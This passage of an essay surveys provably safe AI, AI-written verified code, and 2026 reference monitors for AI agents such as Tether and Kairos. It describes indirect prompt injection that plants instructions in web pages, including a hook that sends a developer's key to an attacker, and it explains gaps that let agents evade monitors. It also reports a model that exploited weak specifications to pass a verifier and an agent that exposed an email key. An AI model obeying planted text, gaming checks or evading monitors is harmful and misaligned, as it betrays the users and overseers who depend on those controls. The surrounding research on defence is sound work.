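The fourth step has a similar problem, because an attack may exist but be too hard to find. Suppose a regulator signs DNA sequences with a 256-bit secret key. An attacker who guessed the key could sign anything, so it is not strictly true that only the regulator can produce a valid signature. But someone trying a trillion keys a second would need more than 10⁵⁷ years on average to find it. Cryptographers therefore try to show that no attacker can succeed in a feasible time, and as Omohundro acknowledges, they often have to assume as an extra axiom that certain functions are hard to reverse. Even the signature condition,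 which is the easiest to specify, therefore lacks the absolute guarantee that the argument requires.

The argument is weaker still for physical devices, because the axioms describe a model of the device. If the property has no proof, the model allows a violation, but the real device may not. Even with a proof, the device may fail in a way that the model leaves out. Omohundro himself gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until electrical interference changes neighbouring cells that the program has no permission to write to. A proof that treats memory as a table of ones and zeros doesn't rule this out.

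Tegmark and Omohundro's argument still supports the narrower claim that an absolute guarantee requires a proof. But they also argue that their approach is probably the only way to avoid existential risk. To support that claim, they would have to show that unproved defences will eventually fail, and the completeness theorem doesn't help them show this.

### Specifying harm and modelling the world

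Critics have objected that the harms people fear most are the hardest to specify. One critic gives the example of a program that sends a series of harmless-looking requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe that server and every other system the program might affect. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that proofs can achieve a great deal before anyone knows how to specify "Don't harm humans", for example by keeping intruders out of computers. Omohundro says that a machine should not make DNA sequences whose safety is unclear, and that a committee or government database could sign the approved ones. The proof would then show that the machine makes only approved sequences, while people would still judge which ones are safe. That seems workable, but it would guarantee much less than a proof of harmlessness.

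A related objection is that nobody can model the physical world well enough. In 2022 researchers simulated one deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a specialist in software testing, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving DNA harmless would take something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He welcomes verified software but thinks that using it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

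Omohundro answers that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary experience, and that a proof doesn't have to simulate a system in detail. His example is an idealised weight on a spring. If *m* is its mass, *v* its speed, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from rest, the energy *E = ½mv² + ½kx²* never changes. Since *½mv²* can't be negative, *x* can never exceed √(2*E/k*). With an energy of 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the weight stays within 20 centimetres of its resting point forever. The proof works because one simple quantity stays constant, and nobody knows of a comparable quantity that would show a virus to be harmless.

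Omohundro also gives the example of bridges, which engineers design safely using tested rules. An AI could submit a bridge design with a proof that the design follows these rules. A critic responded that the rules work because the engineers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could make that happen while obeying all of them. Omohundro agrees that present engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand a powerful AI adversary. He takes this as a reason to develop stronger formal models, which don't exist yet.

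In 2024 David Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and others proposed a broader approach called guaranteed safe AI. It includes an explicit world model, which describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence, ideally a formal proof, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The specification can set a limit on risk, such as *P(harm) ≤ ε*, instead of requiring no risk at all.

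This is more realistic, but someone still has to build the world model, and the limit on the probability of harm has to be very low if people are trying to cause that harm. If each request to a DNA synthesiser had an independent 1% chance of producing a pathogen, an attacker who made 100 requests would have a 63% chance of getting at least one.

Even with a good model, a buyer has to know that the machine in the laboratory matches the one the proof describes, with no faulty transistor or hidden circuit. Omohundro replies that tamper sensors and trustworthy records of each component's manufacture and maintenance can establish this. He accepts that nobody can prevent every physical failure and wants proofs that limit how likely failures are. However, he and Tegmark list formal models of sensors and tamper detection among the unsolved problems. They also note that self-destructing hardware gives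 attackers a new way to disable a machine, by setting off its sensors.

### How well AI writes verified code

The proposal depends on AI writing both programs and proofs, which Tegmark and Omohundro in 2023 called the two really hard steps. Progress since then has been fast. Tegmark (2025), in a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The AI was given a formal specification and had to write a program and a proof that the program met it, a task Tegmark calls "vericoding".

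The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). In one task, the model must write a function that adds two binary numbers stored as lists. The specification requires that the output contain only ones and zeros and that its value equal the sum of the inputs. The models usually had five attempts at each task and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

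In Tegmark's percentages, a task counts as solved if at least one of nine models solved it. The best single model solved 67.5% of tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Rust and 17.9% in Lean. Tegmark also said that success on the easier job of verifying existing programs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year, but the 68% is for one model and the 96% is for several combined. The best single-model result rose from 68% to 89%. Most of the vericoding tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code. On *AlgoVeri*, a 2026 benchmark of 77 classical algorithms, Gemini 3 Flash scored 40.3% in Dafny.

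AI has since written much longer proofs. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proved that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. The proof is about 7,800 lines long and took about 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou guided the model but wrote none of the proof. The model had as a template a proof for a closely related stage, which had taken human experts several months to write. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that an AI agent proved all 32 of the sound theorems in one set of Lean problems about programs, and 159 of 183 in another. In those tests, the programs already existed and the agent only had to write the proofs.

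Proofs are becoming much easier to produce, so the specification is now a larger share of the difficulty. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. For example, a specification for sorting is too weak if it requires only that the output be in order, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

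In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis that Tegmark supervised, Tan (2026) found models learning to exploit such gaps. Tan rewarded a model whenever the verifier accepted its Dafny program, and the success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But the model often exploited weak specifications instead of solving the intended problem, which no proof checker can catch because the proofs are valid. After Tan removed the flawed tasks and let the model revise its answers, training raised the rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

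The checkers are also less simple than the 300-line example suggests. Dafny and the Rust tool Verus rely on far larger automatic solvers, which users have to trust if they accept the results. Lean checks every proof with a small core, which is closer to what Tegmark and Omohundro want, but the models did worst in Lean.

Lean's core also had a serious flaw. In the notes to a release of 28 July, Lean's developers warned that a malicious program could make Lean accept a proof of any statement, including a false one (Lean, 2026). According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, the core had accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The false proof also passed a week-old version of the main independent checker, which had a different bug. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of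 the report and have promised more testing and more independent checkers. A smaller checker would have fewer places for such mistakes, but the case shows that even two checkers can accept a false proof from an untrusted source.

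## Reference monitors built around AI agents in 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme depends on hardware and formal models that don't exist yet, while AI agents are already in wide use. In 2026 several groups built monitors for these agents on Anderson's 1972 pattern and cited him by name. These monitors check each action against a policy, as a security kernel does, and don't require a proof from the agent.

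The old design suits agents because an agent can behave like the Air Force's malicious user, who had legitimate access and ran hostile programs. A coding agent works on a developer's machine with the developer's permissions, but it also reads web pages, messages and files that strangers wrote. The language model receives this text together with the developer's instructions and can't reliably tell the two apart. A stranger can therefore plant an instruction in a web page and have the agent carry it out, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

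### Rules written in the prompt

The simplest defence is to put a rule in the agent's prompt, such as "never upload customer data". Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found that such rules meet none of Anderson's three requirements. The rule isn't tamper-proof, because untrusted text reaches the same model and can override it. Nothing forces the model to apply the rule at every action. Nobody can analyse a large language model well enough to show that it will follow the rule. Li and colleagues conclude that the monitor has to be outside the model.

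Li and colleagues also surveyed how much protection current agents have. They took a list of 116 operating-system mechanisms, such as privilege levels and audit logs, from standard textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in agent software. Only 11 had an equivalent that kept the original's protection, and 65 had no equivalent. For some mechanisms, the documentation didn't show whether a boundary was enforced in code or was only an instruction in the prompt, so they ran 13 experiments covering 25 mechanisms on the command-line agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The results matched their analysis for 16 mechanisms and made it more precise for seven. For the other two, they found weak protection where they had expected none.

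In general, access checks sat in individual tools instead of around the whole agent, agents trusted their own saved records too readily, and sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions. The experiments tested whether a boundary holds, not how often attacks succeed, so they don't measure the risk to users.

Two other common defences are asking the user before each action and having a second language model approve actions. *AeonBox*, by the programming-language researcher Alcides Fonseca, quotes Anthropic's figure that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which suggests that many no longer read them. Fonseca thinks a second model is likely to fail in the same cases as the first, because the two have similar training data.

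### Tether's labels

Tether is a monitor for agents that type commands into a terminal. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, introduce it with an agent that has access to a company's inventory, `data/servers.csv`. The user wants the agent to read the inventory for local checks and to upload harmless status reports to GitHub, but never to send the inventory there. The agent proposes three commands:

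1. Upload `scratch/report.txt` to GitHub.
2. Copy `data/servers.csv` over `scratch/report.txt`.
3. Upload `scratch/report.txt` to GitHub.

The monitor should allow the first command and refuse the third, even though they are identical. A fixed table of permissions can't distinguish them, because the subject, the object and the kind of access are the same both times.

Tether solves the problem by giving every file and network address a label that can change. In the experiments a label has a confidentiality level (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in rising order) and an integrity level (Trusted or Untrusted). Write *σ(r)* for the label of a file or address *r*. Tether also keeps a label *T* for the agent's context, the text the model is working from, and records whether the agent has administrator privileges. Write *a ⊔ b* for the lowest label that is at least as high as both *a* and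 *b*. Leaving out some details about folders and file properties, the main updates are:

- When the agent reads *r*, *T* becomes *T ⊔ σ(r)*.
- When the agent writes to *r*, *σ(r)* becomes *σ(r) ⊔ T*, because the agent may be writing down something it has read.
- When a command copies *r* to *d*, *σ(d)* becomes *σ(r)*. *T* stays the same, because the data never passes through the model.
- An upload changes no labels, but the policy checks them before allowing it.

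Suppose the policy allows an upload only if the file is Public. The inventory starts as Sensitive and the report as Public, so Tether allows the agent to upload the report. When the agent then copies the inventory into the report, the report becomes Sensitive, and Tether refuses the second upload. If the agent copied the inventory through several temporary files, each copy would also be labeled Sensitive. The agent could still upload a different report copied from a public template.

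Other monitors, such as Amazon's Dogwood, keep a log of past actions instead of labels. Dogwood needs a separate pattern for each sequence of copying actions that could link the secret file to the upload. Sistla and colleagues calculate that with *m* kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to *k* steps takes *m + m² + … + mᵏ* patterns. With three kinds of copying action and chains of up to four steps, the total is 120.

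One rule in Tether's policy closely resembles the star property of Bell and LaPadula. The rule lets the agent write to a file only if the file's confidentiality level is at least as high as that of *T*, with exceptions for some working folders. Unlike the level an officer chose when logging in, *T* rises as the agent reads.

### What a command actually did

The labels are correct only if Tether correctly determines what each command did. The processor reported to an early kernel which region of memory a program was trying to use. But a shell command is text that can start any program, and it is hard to tell from the text which files and addresses that program will use. Running the command to find out could cause the damage the monitor is meant to prevent.

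A separate layer called Isolate runs a command in a temporary layer on top of the real file system, so that changes don't reach the real files, and holds outgoing network requests. It also records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, and uses them to work out a sequence of abstract actions. There are 11 kinds of action, including reading, copying and uploading. Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the network requests only if the policy allows the actions.

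System calls show which files a program opened but not what it did with their contents, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Isolate assumes that data may have passed between them. This is the safer assumption, but it causes false alarms. For example, a search through every file on the machine counts as reading all the secret ones, and Tether then blocks later actions that would have been harmless.

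### What Lean proves about Tether

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language and the label updates in Lean. They proved that no added permissive rule can cancel a refusal, that rule order makes no difference, and that a refused action leaves the security state unchanged. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in their experiments. One is that data labelled Secret never reaches a host outside the local network. The proof covers every starting state and every finite sequence of allowed actions. A language model helped write the seven proofs, and Lean checked them. These proofs work step by step, like the proof of Bell and LaPadula's theorem.

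The monitor runs the same Lean definitions that these proofs use. This makes Tether's policy engine an improvement on KSOS, which had a proved specification but separate, unproved code. However, the theorems are about abstract actions. If Isolate misses a copy operation, the file keeps its old label, and the theorem applies to a different sequence of events from the one that occurred.

No proof covers Isolate. Sistla and colleagues tested it by generating file workflows with known correct labels, running them with randomly chosen commands, and checking the results against those labels. They also had an AI attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, target the whole system on ten tasks. The attacker's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the researchers repaired the gaps that it and the random tests exposed. This work was useful, but the final figure shows only that one attacker, which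 was not among the strongest models available by then, had stopped finding gaps. Anderson saw this weakness in such tests in 1972.

### How well Tether worked

For the main evaluation, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent only did its assigned job, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 of the harmful runs within its scope. It also blocked something in 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of the same harmful runs and interfered with 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave Auto Mode Tether's policy, it interfered with fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also caught fewer harmful ones (89.2%).

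Tether's perfect score excludes runs with actions the system can't model, such as background processes or database queries. The researchers also refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so the score partly reflects how well they fitted the rules to these tests. New tasks would probably produce more mistakes.

Even a 4.7% false-alarm rate could be a problem in practice, because attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether would block that run and about 47 harmless ones. A user who sees so many false alarms may start to approve everything.

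### Holding an action

Tether judges a command before the next one starts, but the evidence against an action may come later. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows an online guide while setting up a software project. The guide tells it to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, but this one will try to send the developer's private key to an attacker. When the agent installs it, the monitor has no good way to tell it from a legitimate one. Refusing every such hook would block a lot of legitimate work, but if the monitor allows this one and later stops the theft, the hook is still in the project.

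A monitor that can only allow or refuse requests can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. Any violation of a safety property is evident from the events so far, and no later event can undo it. "Never send the key to an outside address" is a safety property because the monitor can detect the forbidden request when it arrives.

Suppose the policy is that every installed hook must later pass a trial run. The sequence "install" violates the policy if it ends there, but "install, successful trial" satisfies it. This is not a safety property, because a later event can correct the violation. A monitor that must allow or refuse the installation immediately has to either allow it before the trial or block even hooks that would pass. A monitor that can hold the installation can enforce the policy by waiting for the trial and releasing the hook only if it passes.

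In Kairos, published in October 2026, the monitor releases, refuses or defers each action. It puts deferred file changes in a copy that only the agent can see, and the agent carries on as if they had gone through. In one example, the agent's next commit runs a deferred hook inside the copy, the hook tries to send a key, and the policy blocks the attempt. Based on this evidence, a "decision oracle", by default a language model but optionally a person, discards the hook.

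On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, Kairos cut the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without a defence. The checks added about two milliseconds to each file operation or network request, far less than the time a language model takes to respond.

Holding doesn't help when the agent needs the reply to a request before it can go on, because the monitor then has to decide before sending the request. It also wouldn't stop a hook that did nothing suspicious until after its release, if the oracle approved it.

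A monitor that observes only a single run can't enforce certain policies, such as a requirement that secret data have no influence on what the agent publishes. If the agent publishes "yes", the monitor can't determine whether it would have published "no" had the secret been different. Determining that would require comparing two runs. Covert channels raise the same difficulty, and Hempel and colleagues leave them out of their threat model.

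### Proofs about a written policy

NVIDIA's OpenShell separates enforcement from proof. It runs each agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and a supervisor outside the agent's workload checks outgoing requests against a policy. A separate program, the policy prover, analyses the policy itself, using an automatic solver called Z3 to answer questions such as whether data can leave the sandbox and whether the agent can write somewhere it should only read.

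A prover turns the policy into a formula and uses a solver to search for a request that the policy allows but the operator wants to forbid. If the solver shows that none exists, the result covers every request the formula can describe. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a similar tool in August for policies in its Common Expression Language. The tool can determine, for instance, whether any combination of inputs would let an unapproved request into a production system.

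These proofs cover only the rules as written and the features that the prover models. They don't show that the supervisor enforces the rules correctly. In an experimental extension for approving policy changes automatically, OpenShell's developers had the prover return "unsupported" for several features, including rules that deny access. This is right because a prover that ignored a feature could approve a change it hadn't fully analysed.

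A correct proof also can't make up for a policy language that can't express the necessary distinction. Sistla and colleagues wrote an OpenShell policy for their inventory example. It lets the agent read the data folder, write to the scratch folder and upload to GitHub, so it allows all three commands. A prover could correctly warn that data can leave. But the language can't make an upload depend on where the file's contents came from, so the operator would have to block harmless uploads too or accept the risk to the inventory.

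An OpenShell agent that runs into a restriction can propose a policy change, but NVIDIA leaves the final approval to the user. The prover can help the user see what the change would permit, but not whether to permit it. Judging by Anthropic's figure of 97%, users will probably approve most of what they see.

### Complete mediation

Fonseca found that a monitor can easily miss an agent's actions when he built Fronteira, a proxy that checked agents' calls to outside services against logical rules. The proxy received calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that many agents use. But in Fonseca's account, quoted in *The layer the agent cannot reach* (Foma, 2026), a blog post by an AI agent, coding agents also opened files, browsed the web and called services directly, without going through the proxy. One agent changed a server's configuration in a way that exposed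 a key to Fonseca's email service, and spammers used the account until he noticed. The proxy never received this action, so its rules could not have blocked it. Fonseca no longer believes that MCP proxies can serve as security boundaries for agents.

A proxy can still work if the agent has no other way to reach outside services. Willison (2026), in *Comment*, agrees that an agent with a terminal and open internet access has almost no need for MCP, but thinks the protocol is useful for more restricted agents because it lets an operator control which services they reach. Fonseca's other prototype, AeonBox, takes this approach. Its agent has no terminal and can act only through a GitHub library whose rules stop it from posting publicly after it has read private data. The agent can therefore do much less than an ordinary coding agent.

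Tether and Kairos let the agent keep its terminal and put the monitor underneath, where tool calls and agent-written scripts produce the same kinds of file and network operations. This is much closer to what Anderson asked for. Kairos still assumes that its monitored channels are the only ways out, apart from the connection to the model provider, which it trusts not to help the attacker. Tether can't follow what happens inside databases and background processes, so a strict policy has to block them.

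### The size of what must be trusted

Hempel and colleagues cite Anderson's three requirements but assume that their monitor is tamper-proof and small, and that it and the host computer work correctly. Kairos's guarantee that no action takes effect before the monitor releases it therefore depends on software that nobody has verified. The trusted computing base also includes the layer that isolates the agent's virtual machine.

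Tether's longer list includes the operating-system kernel, the system-call tracer, the temporary file layer, the network proxy, Isolate, and Lean and its compiler. The kernel is Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of source code, though any one machine uses only part of it. Anderson thought even the GCOS III supervisor, which was far smaller, was too big to analyse. Both systems are well-placed monitors on top of a large operating system that their users have to trust, so by Anderson's standard neither is a security kernel.

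### Authorization and intent

A monitor can decide some questions without knowing what the user wants. To enforce a rule that Secret data stays on the local network, for example, it needs only the data's label and destination. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes a similar rule for GitHub, under which an agent that has read both an untrusted public message and a private project cannot post publicly, whatever its stated purpose.

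Rules like this also block things the user wants, such as having an agent publish a summary of a private project. Label-based security systems often include a way to lower a label for such cases, but Tether leaves it out because the benchmark policy didn't need it. An organisation that added it would have to decide which program or person may lower a label, and would then face the trusted-process problem that KSOS never solved.

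The Kairos experiments indicate how much of an agent's work depends on judging the user's intent. When Hempel and colleagues had the monitor refuse every action that the written policy couldn't approve, the agent completed only 42.7% of its ordinary tasks, about half as many as with the oracle. In these tests, the oracle made the agent more useful without measurably changing how well attackers did. But the oracle reads untrusted text when it compares each action with the user's request, so an attacker can try to mislead it as well as the agent. Hempel and colleagues therefore measure how well authorization works and claim a guarantee only for confinement.

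Other harmful actions break no rule about where data may go. An agent with permission to edit a program can put a harmful change in the file the user asked it to edit. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena required judging the content of the agent's work. They suggest adding trusted language-model classifiers for such cases, but any guarantee would then hold only when the classifier is right.
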